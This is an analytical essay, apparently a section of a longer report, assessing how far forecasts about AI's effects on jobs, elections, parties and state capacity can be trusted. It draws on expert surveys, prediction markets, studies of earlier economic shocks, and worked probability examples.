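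A simple rule that predicts no change scores well on average because little changes in most years, but it fails when a shock transforms politics. This is a reason to base forecasts on what followed earlier shocks, such as governing parties losing votes, rather than on the previous election result. However, there are few past shocks to learn from.

*When expert predictions fail* (2024), a review of research on social scientists' predictions, attributes failed predictions to theories that leave out the size of effects or apply findings about individuals to whole societies. Inferring a national swing from the views of people who lose their jobs is an example of the second fault. The review recommends copying weather forecasting, which combines general models with local data. That seems sensible, but economists get much less feedback than weather forecasters, who can check their forecasts every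 day. An economist who predicts the politics of a banking crisis may wait ten years for the result and never see another crisis like it.

Social scientists predict laboratory results better than chance, and language models can now do this too. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict 476 effects from 70 American survey experiments, many of them about political attitudes. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects and were at least as good as those of human forecasters. That year Ezra Karger and colleagues found that superforecasters were still more accurate than the best language models on questions about future events. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this may no longer be true.

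Predicting the results of survey experiments could help forecast whom people will blame for a shock, which is one step between the shock and a vote. A model might now predict the result of a study like Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment with the closing garment plant. But survey experiments do not test which party takes up the grievance, so such a prediction would leave that question open.

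## 2023 to 2026: forecasts of what AI will do to politics and government

Experts have made many forecasts about AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most are about how many people will lose work or income. Far fewer experts have tried to predict whom those people would blame, which party would gain or whether governments could cope.

### How much work AI will replace

The most careful survey of expert opinion is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, including Tetlock. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

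Respondents estimated the chances of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The average economist gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%.

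Even so, the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical official and private forecasts. Economists pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants and data centres take years to build.

The researchers also asked what would happen if AI advanced rapidly. In that case, experts expected growth of around 4% a year. They expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. Economists' 80% range for the 2050 rate ran from 45.5% to 61%. The upper end is close to today's level and the lower end is far below anything since American records began in 1948, so politicians would face very different electorates at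 each.

Experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how fast AI would improve. Better forecasts of AI's capabilities would therefore do little to help them agree on its effects on jobs, and even less on its effects on voting.

Their 14% for rapid progress may also be out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, also runs a monthly panel of AI experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes one of the panel's forecasts. In April 2026, the best AI model could finish software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, with 80% reliability. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing group METR reported a model that had reached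 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Company heads have made bolder predictions. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, *The AI Layoff Trap*, 2026). Amodei's deadline is 2030 and Dorsey's is February 2027. But Amodei sells the technology and Dorsey was justifying layoffs, so both had reasons to describe AI as powerful.

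Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expect milder but uneven effects. In the site's *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, they predict that total employment will fall by 2035 while median wages rise, and that unemployment among new graduates will nearly double from its 2025 level. Economic forecasts like these already include a guess about politics, since one contributor named the response of governments as the main uncertainty and another thought that public resistance might slow AI down.

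### The political questions that forecasters have answered

Karger and colleagues did not ask about elections, parties or unrest in their main questions. They came closest by asking about six policies that governments might adopt in response to AI. A universal basic income had the support of 37% of economists and 48% of the public, while a guaranteed job had the support of 14% and 57%. Economists most favoured retraining for displaced workers, with 72% in support, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that they gave it only a 10% chance of happening, which is a political forecast of a sort.

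LEAP asked about democracy directly in May and June 2026. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert expected about the same number of the ten to be authoritarian in 2040, but saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join China and Russia if AI advances rapidly. The more pessimistic forecasters argued that AI improves the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

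It helps to work out what 25% implies. If each of the eight has the same chance *p* of becoming authoritarian by 2040, and their fates are independent, the chance that at least two do so is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^8-8p(1-p)^7$$

This equals 25% when *p* is about 12%, or 0.9% a year. The EIU has not classed any of the eight as authoritarian since its index began in 2006. If the yearly risk were 0.9%, that would happen about a quarter of the time, so the record does not refute the forecast.

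The size of the fall is a better reason for doubt. A country counts as authoritarian on the index if it scores 4 or less out of 10. Hungary, the clearest case of democratic decline in the European Union, fell only from about 7.5 in 2006 to 6.5 in 2024. According to Democracy Without Borders, seven countries changed category in the 2025 index, and only Angola became authoritarian. The experts were therefore imagining a much faster decline than any large, rich democracy has recently had, though in a world where AI surpasses people at most tasks.

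Most questions on public forecasting platforms are about whether AI will become an election issue. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* uses Gallup's regular poll on the country's most important problem. Manifold users bet play money. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* include one about federal law.

| Question | Forecast | Source |
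|---|---|---|
| At least two of eight large democracies become authoritarian by 2040, if AI advances rapidly | 25% | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 |
| The US, UK or EU restricts the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 |
| Share of Americans who name AI or technology as the top problem in January 2028 | 19.3% and 11.7% at different times | Metaculus |
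| AI is among American voters' top five issues in 2028 | 58% | Manifold, December 2025 |
| AI is a central issue in the 2026 midterms | 49% | Manifold, May 2026 |
| Congress passes a law regulating AI before 2026 | 1% | RAND Forecasting Initiative, December 2025 |

Some of these forecasts provide very little evidence of how well experts predict. RAND's forecasters were right, but only 26 days remained in which they could have been proved wrong. A 49% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.26 if the event happens and 0.24 if it does not, so the outcome hardly helps distinguish a good forecaster from a bad one.

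The Metaculus question has a different weakness because, if AI destroys jobs, people may tell Gallup that the country's main problem is unemployment rather than AI. In September 2026, 31% of Americans named an economic issue, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. AI could therefore cause a voters' revolt even if few people name it as the top problem. No question in the table is about which party would gain.

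### Who might revolt, and over what

Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, told Axios in May 2025 that job losses from AI would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. He expected AI to wipe out the office jobs in which people under 30 start their careers. In *The Coming AI Backlash* (2026), McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, predicted that AI policy would be the most important issue of the 2028 election. McGuire argued that appeals to national productivity would not calm people who had lost their livelihoods. AI was already unpopular, with 26% of voters viewing it positively and 46% negatively.

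McGuire's forecast is easy to score because it specifies a place and a date, but a lot would have to happen for it to come true. AI had no visible effect on the 2024 election, and the Manifold users who gave AI a 58% chance of reaching the top five must have thought first place less likely. McGuire also estimated that AI models would be 250 times more capable by the 2028 election, or about eight doublings at one every four months, but models' capabilities are a poor guide to how many voters they will affect.

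Neither Bannon nor McGuire said who would benefit. Politicians on the left are competing with Bannon for the issue. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders published a staff report that used ChatGPT to estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years.

Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, predicted in *Nature* in 2010 that instability in the United States would peak around 2020. That forecast looked good after the riots of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Turchin blames the instability on "elite overproduction", meaning that universities produce more ambitious graduates than there are good positions for them. In 2023 he argued that AI would make this surplus worse by taking work from lawyers and other professionals. He may be right, but Luttwak's similar forecast of 1994 about insecure office workers mostly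 failed.

If workers do lose out, voters may demand redistribution. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use a theoretical model to argue that a basic income would not slow the layoffs. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving *s*. The worker then spends less, and this costs the industry sales of ℓ, but each of its *N* firms bears only ℓ/*N* of that loss. If *k* measures how quickly further automation becomes harder, the share of jobs that firms automate and the share that would maximise their joint profits are

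$$\alpha_{\text{actual}}=\frac{s-\ell/N}{k}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{best}}=\frac{s-\ell}{k}$$

Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and AI costs $30, so *s* is $70. If displaced workers replace 30% of their lost income and would have spent half of the remainder on the industry's products, ℓ is $35. With very many firms, ℓ/*N* is close to zero, so firms automate twice as many jobs as would be best for them collectively. A basic income supports the people who lose their jobs but does not change this calculation. In the model, only a tax on each automated task does. If the model is right, a government could meet the demand for redistribution and still face anger about disappearing jobs. The result depends on assumptions, such as all firms being alike, and is not an estimate from data.

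Von Knebel (2026) is more pessimistic in *Tearing at the Seams?*, expecting mass automation to weaken democracy by making ordinary people less useful to the powerful. In this account, elites extended the vote partly because they needed soldiers, taxpayers and educated workers. AI could replace many of the soldiers and workers, make repression cheaper and increase inequality, which gives the rich more to fear from voters. Amodei made a similar argument in 2025, saying that people's leverage in a democracy comes from the economic value they create.

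McGuire expects people who lose their jobs to force a change of policy, whereas von Knebel expects them to lose the power to do so. Both could be right at different times, with a backlash in the 2020s and powerlessness later, but von Knebel gives no dates or probabilities.

The earliest organised opposition to AI has formed around data centres, the buildings full of computers that run it. Residents complain mostly about electricity bills, water and land. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In November 2025 Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility regulator by more than 20 points, after a campaign about power prices in a state with many new data centres. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later called for a national halt to data centre construction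 until strong regulations are in place. Forecasters who calculate a county's exposure from its mix of jobs would miss this opposition, because a county can host a data centre and have few jobs that AI threatens.

### Weaker states or stronger ones?

Forecasters disagree about whether AI will increase or reduce governments' capacity to govern. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 foreign policy experts about 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI. Three quarters expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over states, and almost 70% thought the leading AI companies would be the most powerful non-state actors.

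On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. LEAP's experts had just given a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI release by 2030. The order did not count towards that forecast because the models had already been released. It is still decent evidence against the idea that governments are losing control of AI companies, at least in the country where the company is based. Other governments had much less say over whether their citizens could use the models.

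More than 70% of the CFR's experts thought that a serious accident was the most likely trigger for better governance. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the panel gives even odds that it will come by 2035. Together, these forecasts imply about a 31% chance by 2035, so governments that wait for an accident would probably not see one during the period that the CFR's experts were forecasting.

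Lost tax revenue is another common worry. In 2018 the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider warned that tax systems favour machines over workers, because firms can deduct the cost of machines while governments tax wages. Suppose a government collects 25% of labour income and 15% of capital income (invented rates). If the economy has size *Y* and workers receive a share *s* of it, revenue is

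$$R = Y\,[0.25s + 0.15(1-s)]$$

An economy of 100 in which workers receive 60% of income yields 21 in tax revenue. In the economists' rapid scenario, the 2050 economy is 25% larger than they otherwise expect. An economy of 125 would yield less than 21 only if workers' share fell below 18%. Lost jobs therefore need not bankrupt a state. But mobile capital is hard to tax, and the government would need more money to support people out of work.

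Experts who expect AI to strengthen states mostly point to cheaper administration and better enforcement. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used an AI assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But a later evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year.

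AI can also create work for the state. Since 2023, judges have found hundreds of court filings that cite cases invented by chatbots. Earlier automated systems caused worse trouble. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for checks, and it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

AI can also strengthen a state in ways many citizens would not welcome. McGuire points out that American agencies can buy people's location, spending and browsing records without a warrant, and that AI now makes it easy to analyse them all. Von Knebel expects AI to help dictators process information, traditionally one of their weaknesses. Both forecasts suggest that AI may improve a government's ability to watch people sooner than its ability to serve them, but neither includes a way to measure whether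 this is happening.

### AI fakes and the 2024 elections

The best test so far of a forecast about AI and politics came in 2024, when more than 60 countries held national elections. That January the World Economic Forum published a survey in which almost 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum warned that fakes could undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments and lead to violent protest. Days later, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

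Researchers found little evidence that AI had large effects on elections in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections and found that half were not meant to deceive. They judged that the creators of the rest could have made similar content cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute in London found only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that spread widely during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no evidence that they changed the results.

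The forecasters were right that AI would make fakes cheap and common, but mostly wrong about the political effect. They seem to have assumed that fakes were scarce before AI, although people who wanted to believe false stories could already find plenty. Officials responded to the warnings, and American regulators banned AI voices in unsolicited calls within weeks of the New Hampshire case. But fakes had little visible effect even in countries that took few precautions, so prevention probably explains only part of why the forecasts were wrong.

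In a more serious case, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, citing a manipulated online campaign that used AI. But the evidence mostly concerned coordinated TikTok accounts and undeclared spending, and AI's role remains unclear.

The 2024 elections were also a poor test of chatbots that argue with voters one at a time. In an experiment on Americans before the election, published in *Nature* in December 2025, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is a larger effect than most political advertising has, but the participants had agreed to have a conversation, and most voters might not.

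### Jobs, the midterms and Congress

Early evidence on jobs is mixed, and most of it concerns young people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Their August 2026 paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, put employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations 19% below that of their peers.

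Two Danish researchers found a similar fall, according to Karger and colleagues, but it was no larger in firms that had adopted AI. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no clear fall in the total number of workers. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something other than AI, such as weak demand, may therefore explain part of the decline.

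These findings fit Bannon's forecast about entry-level jobs better than Amodei's forecast of mass unemployment, which could still come true by 2030. The effects are too small to have changed many votes yet. People aged 22 to 25 are a small share of the electorate and vote less than older people, though their parents may share their worries.

Investors in AI expected the technology to matter in the November 2026 midterms. In August 2025 some of them launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. This spending reflects donors' fears and is not evidence of what voters cared about. As with tariffs, good estimates of AI's effect on votes will take time.

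Members of Congress have moved faster than most forecasters of public opinion expected, though they have not yet passed a major law. As of 4 December 2026 they had proposed three major measures to regulate the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Democratic senator Adam Schiff's proposal would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Only one of the three, a discussion draft, had a Republican backer. The proposals address dangerous technology, whereas most forecasts of a backlash were about lost jobs.

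### What workers say about AI and politics

Jacobs also used his June and July 2026 survey of 8,234 adults in four countries to test the link between AI and political discontent. Google DeepMind, where he works, supported the survey and has an interest in how the public sees AI. But his conclusion that a basic income would not fully compensate displaced workers is not flattering to the industry.

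People who thought AI likely to replace their job were not significantly more likely to intend to vote for a right-wing or populist party. This is evidence against the idea that fear of AI has already produced a new populist vote, but the estimate is imprecise. Among workers who value their job for its own sake, the largest group, the margin of error is wide enough that a party with, for example, 20% support could have nearly 3 points more among people who feel one standard deviation more threatened. That difference would be as large as the best-known estimate for robots and the radical right in Western Europe. Including India among the four countries also makes the result harder to interpret, because a vote for the nationalist right there is a vote for the government.

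Jacobs also found that people who expected AI to replace their job tended to be more positive about its effect on their country's politics. Many of them thought AI would increase the work available in their industry, so they may have expected to find another job easily. People who expected AI to damage jobs across their industry were much more pessimistic about politics, and in Britain they were more likely to think the system is rigged. Jacobs cautions that the causation could run the other way, since people who already distrust the system may expect the worst from AI.

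## How much confidence the record allows in forecasts about AI

Most forecasts about AI and politics cannot yet be checked against outcomes. The best evidence on how far to trust them is how well experts predicted the political consequences of earlier economic shocks, but that record is useful only where AI resembles those shocks.

### Which earlier shock AI resembles

| | Chinese imports | Industrial robots | Financial crises | AI |
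|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a decade | Decades | Months | Slow in the job figures so far, but could accelerate |
| Places | A small number of factory towns | Car-making and other factory regions | Whole countries | Almost everywhere, slightly more in big cities |
| Who loses | Mostly factory workers without degrees | Factory workers and young people who would have joined them | Workers, savers and homeowners of all kinds | Office workers, many with degrees |
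| Visible culprit | China and the politicians who signed trade deals | Almost none | Banks and the governments that rescued them | Well-known companies and their chief executives |
| Gains | Cheaper goods for most people | Profits and some new service jobs | Almost none | New jobs in some places so far; later gains unknown |

The main difference between AI and Chinese imports is that exposure to AI is spread more evenly across the United States. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, compares the two in *AI versus the China Shock*. The ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had about 5.8 times the average exposure, while the ten most exposed to AI have only about 1.2 times the average.

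The geographic spread of AI exposure matters for measuring its political effects as well as for predicting them. Suppose votes move in proportion to exposure and the average zone shifts by 2 points (an invented figure). The hardest-hit zones would shift by 11.6 points if AI were as concentrated as the import shock, but by only 2.4 points with AI's actual pattern of exposure. An economist comparing places would easily detect the gap between the hardest-hit and average zones in the first case and probably miss it in the second, although the average voter moved just as far in both. In this respect AI looks more like inflation or a banking crisis, which reach voters everywhere at once.

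The workers at risk from AI are also different from those at risk from Chinese imports. The Economic Innovation Group counts about 6 million Americans, or 5% of workers, in the industries that Chinese imports hit hardest, and most of them had no education beyond high school. About 27% of workers are in occupations where AI could do at least half of the tasks, and most of those workers have a bachelor's degree. The 27% estimate relies partly on judgements by an early version of GPT-4, so the share is probably higher now.

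The researchers expect educated workers to cope better. Low-paid workers in the industries that faced the most Chinese competition lost about 1.2 years of earnings over 16 years, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing. In *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) similarly judge that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million Americans in highly exposed jobs could cope fairly well with changing jobs, but that 6.1 million, mostly clerical workers, could not.

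This is good evidence about earnings but weaker evidence about votes. Workers in Kurer's study turned to right-wing populists while they still had their jobs, because they were losing status. Many factory workers also had a lot to lose. In 2000, 43% of manufacturing workers without degrees were among the best-paid third of all earners, compared with 23% of those without degrees in other industries, according to Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*. A programmer who has to take a job in a shop would suffer a similar fall. Angelo's *The 'Wired Belt' may be the next frontier of American political power* (2026) reports a warning from Tufts University researchers that white-collar suburbs could revolt, and that politicians may find these voters harder to ignore than laid-off factory workers.

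Voters have rarely blamed machines for their losses. Research cited by Antoniades and colleagues finds that workers blame trade and immigration instead. AI may be easier to blame, because its makers are famous and some have publicly predicted mass job losses. Employers also link layoffs to AI. Fortune (2026) reports about 49,000 such layoffs by spring 2026, compared with about 55,000 in all of 2025, though some were at technology firms that wanted the money for data centres. But the best-known AI companies are American, so the United States cannot punish them with tariffs, and Americans may not feel the extra anger that people feel when jobs go abroad.

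Forecasters could easily misread the early evidence on AI's economic gains as a lasting advantage for Democrats. Antoniades and colleagues found that where AI's share of job openings per unemployed person was one standard deviation higher, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 3.4 points. They attribute part of this rise to educated workers moving in, who tend to vote Democratic wherever they live, and the rest to moderates rewarding the president's party for a good local economy. That reaction helped Democrats in 2024, when they held the presidency, but the same reaction in 2028 would help Republicans.

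### The case that nothing in the past applies

Some people argue that AI is too different for any of these comparisons to help. Amodei, as Ojha reports in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, argues that when one profession shrinks, people usually move to another that needs similar abilities, for example from finance to consulting or law. He says AI can do the work in all of these at once, and probably in most of the new jobs that would otherwise appear.

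In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay on the site Free Systems, the political scientist Andrew Hall notes that output and jobs fall together in an ordinary recession. If AI works as its makers predict, output will boom while jobs disappear, and he knows of no modern American precedent on that scale. Recent estimates suggest that a governing party loses about one percentage point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, but nobody knows whether this holds when the economy is growing fast. The 2020 election showed the problem on a smaller scale, when models based on income and models based on output predicted opposite landslides.

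The usual reply is that people have often claimed that this time is different and been wrong. Norbert Wiener in 1949, the signatories of 1964 and Andrew Yang in 2018 all expected machines to cause mass unemployment soon, and it did not come. Hall adds that educated people in the 1960s were convinced a "population bomb" would become a defining issue. Researchers at Brookings found that the mix of occupations had changed only marginally faster in ChatGPT's first few years than after the arrival of computers and the internet, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. Amodei has also softened his message. By May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he was stressing that AI would transform and multiply jobs, though perhaps not fast enough for the workers it displaced. He could later point to whichever claim came true, so the one to score is his dated forecast from 2025, of 10–20% unemployment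 within five years.

The reply is only moderately strong. Economists who assumed that things would go as before have also been wrong. They expected workers displaced by Chinese imports to move to better jobs, and many never did. Three or four false alarms about machines should make mass job loss seem less likely, but they don't rule it out, particularly as AI can already do much of the work that earlier machines could not. The Economic Innovation Group's researchers doubt that AI will cause a huge, sudden loss of jobs, but admit that if it did, comparisons with earlier shocks would be pointless. The record is therefore a reasonable guide to the political effects of moderate job losses, but a poor guide to those of Amodei's scenario.

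### Which claims about AI deserve trust

If AI causes large and visible losses of income, forecasters can safely predict some political reaction. It is uncertain whether those losses will come, and the automation forecasts were wrong on that question.

The one dependable forecast about political direction is that voters tend to turn against whoever governs. Predicting who will benefit is much harder. Studies of robots would suggest the radical right, but parties' positions on AI so far suggest otherwise. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used a language model to analyse what members of 33 parliaments said about AI and work in about 1.5 million speeches between 2023 and 2026. Radical-right parties mostly joined the mainstream right in welcoming AI. Radical-left parties were the clearest supporters of restrictions, and Green parties were split.

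Of the responses that politicians mentioned, 55% concerned investment and adoption, 22% regulation or restriction, 21% training and only 2% compensation. Research on automation had led scholars to expect a debate mostly about compensation. These positions could easily change, since AI and work still took up less than 1% of parliamentary speech in 2026. Governing parties were also friendlier to AI than opposition parties of the same type, so some parties will probably shift their position when they enter or leave government.

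Forecasts of how much AI will change politics deserve little trust, especially when they predict large changes. Retrospective studies mostly estimate that a single cause shifted the vote by 0.5 to 3 percentage points, so a forecast that AI alone will transform a party system has to assume job losses far larger than those in the data. Forecasts of timing are useful for a few months ahead. Beyond that, the timing depends on when elections are held and when a party takes up the issue.

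Earlier forecasts were often strongest on where a shock would hit, because economists could calculate exposure from local jobs. For AI, such a forecast has already gone wrong once. According to the think tank AEI, a 2019 Brookings study expected automation to hit rural areas hardest, but generative AI upended its assumptions. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) finds that 62 of the 100 most exposed American counties voted Democratic in 2024. Among the swing states, Arizona and Georgia are highly exposed, while Nevada is the least exposed state of all. But exposure ranges only from about 10% of work in states such as Mississippi to about 17% in the most exposed places, so geographic differences in exposure are a weak basis for predicting where votes will move.

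Forecasts that a backlash will be short have the least support. The political effects of the surge in Chinese imports outlasted the surge, and the AI shock may have no end date, since AI's capabilities are still growing.

### A worked example

Someone might forecast that AI job losses will bring an anti-AI party into government by 2032 in a particular rich democracy with proportional representation, where small parties can join coalitions. Five things have to happen for this forecast to be right, and the chances below are illustrative.

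| Link | Chance, if the earlier links have happened | Chance that everything so far has happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large, visible job losses | 0.7 | 70% |
| Voters mainly blame AI for them | 0.7 | 49% |
| A new or small party makes restricting AI its main cause | 0.6 | 29% |
| That party wins enough seats to matter | 0.6 | 18% |
| It joins the government by the end of 2032 | 0.5 | 9% |

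Each link seems more likely than not, or at worst even, but together they give

$$0.7\times0.7\times0.6\times0.6\times0.5\approx0.09$$

The starting figure is also generous, since economists gave rapid AI progress only a 14% chance by 2030.

Multiplying the chances of each step in a forecast works only if each chance assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. In August 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six stages with a 50% chance at each. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that after Trump had passed four of them, this method implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. A candidate who has survived four difficult stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. NECSI, a complex-systems research institute, similarly criticised Silver for treating the stages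 as independent.

If AI had destroyed many jobs in a country and voters blamed it, politicians there would have far more reason to campaign against it than they do now. A forecaster who takes this into account might raise the last three probabilities to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which would bring the overall probability up to 16%.

Yudkowsky also warns that people tend to choose middling probabilities for each stage of a forecast, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by adding stages. Ten stages at 0.7 each give less than 3%. Tetlock's foxes made the opposite mistake, giving detailed scenarios too much probability. Breaking a forecast into stages is still useful because it shows which assumption matters most and what to watch for. A participant in Tetlock's tournament project recalled that its best forecasters did it all the time.

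The event could also come about by other routes. A large existing party might take up the cause, making a new party unnecessary. In New Zealand the Greens, who already had seats in parliament, promised in October 2026 to regulate AI, according to the Otago Daily Times' *'We don't work for AI'*. In the United States this route looked blocked that autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI Industry*, reported that neither party was willing to use voters' mistrust of AI companies in the midterms. If the other routes have a 5% chance of succeeding when the main one fails, the total probability is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.05, or about 13%. A government elected out of anger over electricity bills would not count, even if people later cited it as proof that the forecast was right.

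Whether a forecast names a country changes its probability more than any of these adjustments. If the event has a 9% chance in each of ten countries and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it happens in at least one is about 60%. The true figure would be lower, because job losses would probably come to all ten or to none. A forecaster who does not name the country still has a better chance of being right.

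### Pulling a confident forecast towards a base rate

Suppose instead that an expert simply says that the chance is 60%. The sensible correction is a weighted average of the expert's figure *e* and the base rate *b*:

$$p = w\,e + (1-w)\,b$$

The weight *w* is 1 for complete trust in the expert and 0 for none. The best cases for a base rate are probably other parties that formed around a technology. Germany's Greens, founded in 1980 partly by opponents of nuclear power, took 18 years to join the national government. The Czech Pirates, from a movement that began with internet freedom and copyright, took 12 years, and Finland's Greens took about eight. Many similar parties never entered government. A base rate of 5% within six years seems reasonable, though it is a judgement, not a measured frequency.

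| Weight on the expert | Expert says 60% | Expert says 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 19% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 48% |
| 0.65 | 41% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 90% |

The weight given to the expert matters more here than the exact base rate. With a weight of 0.25 on the expert who says 60%, doubling the base rate from 5% to 10% raises the combined forecast only from 19% to 23%. Doubling the weight to 0.5 instead raises it to 33%.

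Past forecasts can suggest how much weight to give an expert's forecast relative to the base rate. When Tetlock's experts said 90%, they were right about 70% of the time. His questions had three possible answers, so the base rate was one third, and a weight of about 0.65 turns 90% into 70%. That weight is probably too high for AI. Tetlock's questions were mostly about the next few years and familiar subjects such as growth and elections, whereas the claim about 2032 depends on a technology, a party and a coalition that do not exist yet. *When expert predictions fail* also finds no conclusive evidence that specialist knowledge improves forecasts of social change. A weight of 0.1 to 0.25 seems fairer, and it turns an expert's 60% into 11% to 19%. The five links gave 9% to 16%, so the two methods roughly agree, although both rest on invented probabilities.

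### Reasons for more confidence, and for less

Forecasters of the political effects of AI have much faster data than those who wrote about trade in the 1990s. Equitable Growth (2025) notes that researchers could trace the long-run effects of Chinese imports only because those imports had stabilised after 2010. Chueri and Törnberg measured what parties were saying about AI in 2026 and published the result the same year. AI companies also release data on which occupations use their models. Faster data should help, because pandemic forecasters improved a good deal once they had six months of new data.

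Forecasters now make more conditional forecasts, and tournaments record who was right. These methods will make short-range forecasts more accurate and show sooner which experts are overconfident. But forecasters cannot tell from data on who uses AI which party leader will decide to campaign against it, and no tournament has yet scored many questions about such decisions.

Forecasts about AI deserve less confidence mainly because AI may change the forecasters, the media and the state at the same time. If many forecasters consult the same few models, their errors will be alike, as they were when forecasters relied on the same polls in 2016. Voters are consulting AI models too. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tests how six chatbots help people write about the issues in Sweden's September 2026 general election, the country's first since ChatGPT's release. Many young Swedes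 use such tools, and young voters switch parties more often than others. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) describes campaigns using AI to contact voters, predict their behaviour and produce material.

Governments may get better at monitoring protesters or paying benefits quickly, and either would change how grievances affect politics. Applying estimates from earlier shocks to AI means assuming that newspapers, parties and police work roughly as they did before. That assumption is reasonable for 2027 but doubtful for 2040, so forecasts for later years deserve less confidence, and most of the benefits of better data shrink too.

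### Deciding with weak forecasts

Governments cannot wait for better forecasts, but they can make many good decisions without them. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Robert Lempert of the research organisation RAND argues that basing advice on predictions can lead to worse decisions and undermine trust when surprises are certain. Under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on how the system works, Lempert and others instead recommend testing each policy against many possible futures and choosing one that does tolerably well in most of them.

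For example, suppose a government has three options for helping displaced workers, with these total costs to society (invented units):

| Option | Few job losses | Rapid job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Start a large permanent programme now | 40 | 30 |
| Prepare a programme that starts only if losses reach a set level | 3 | 45 |

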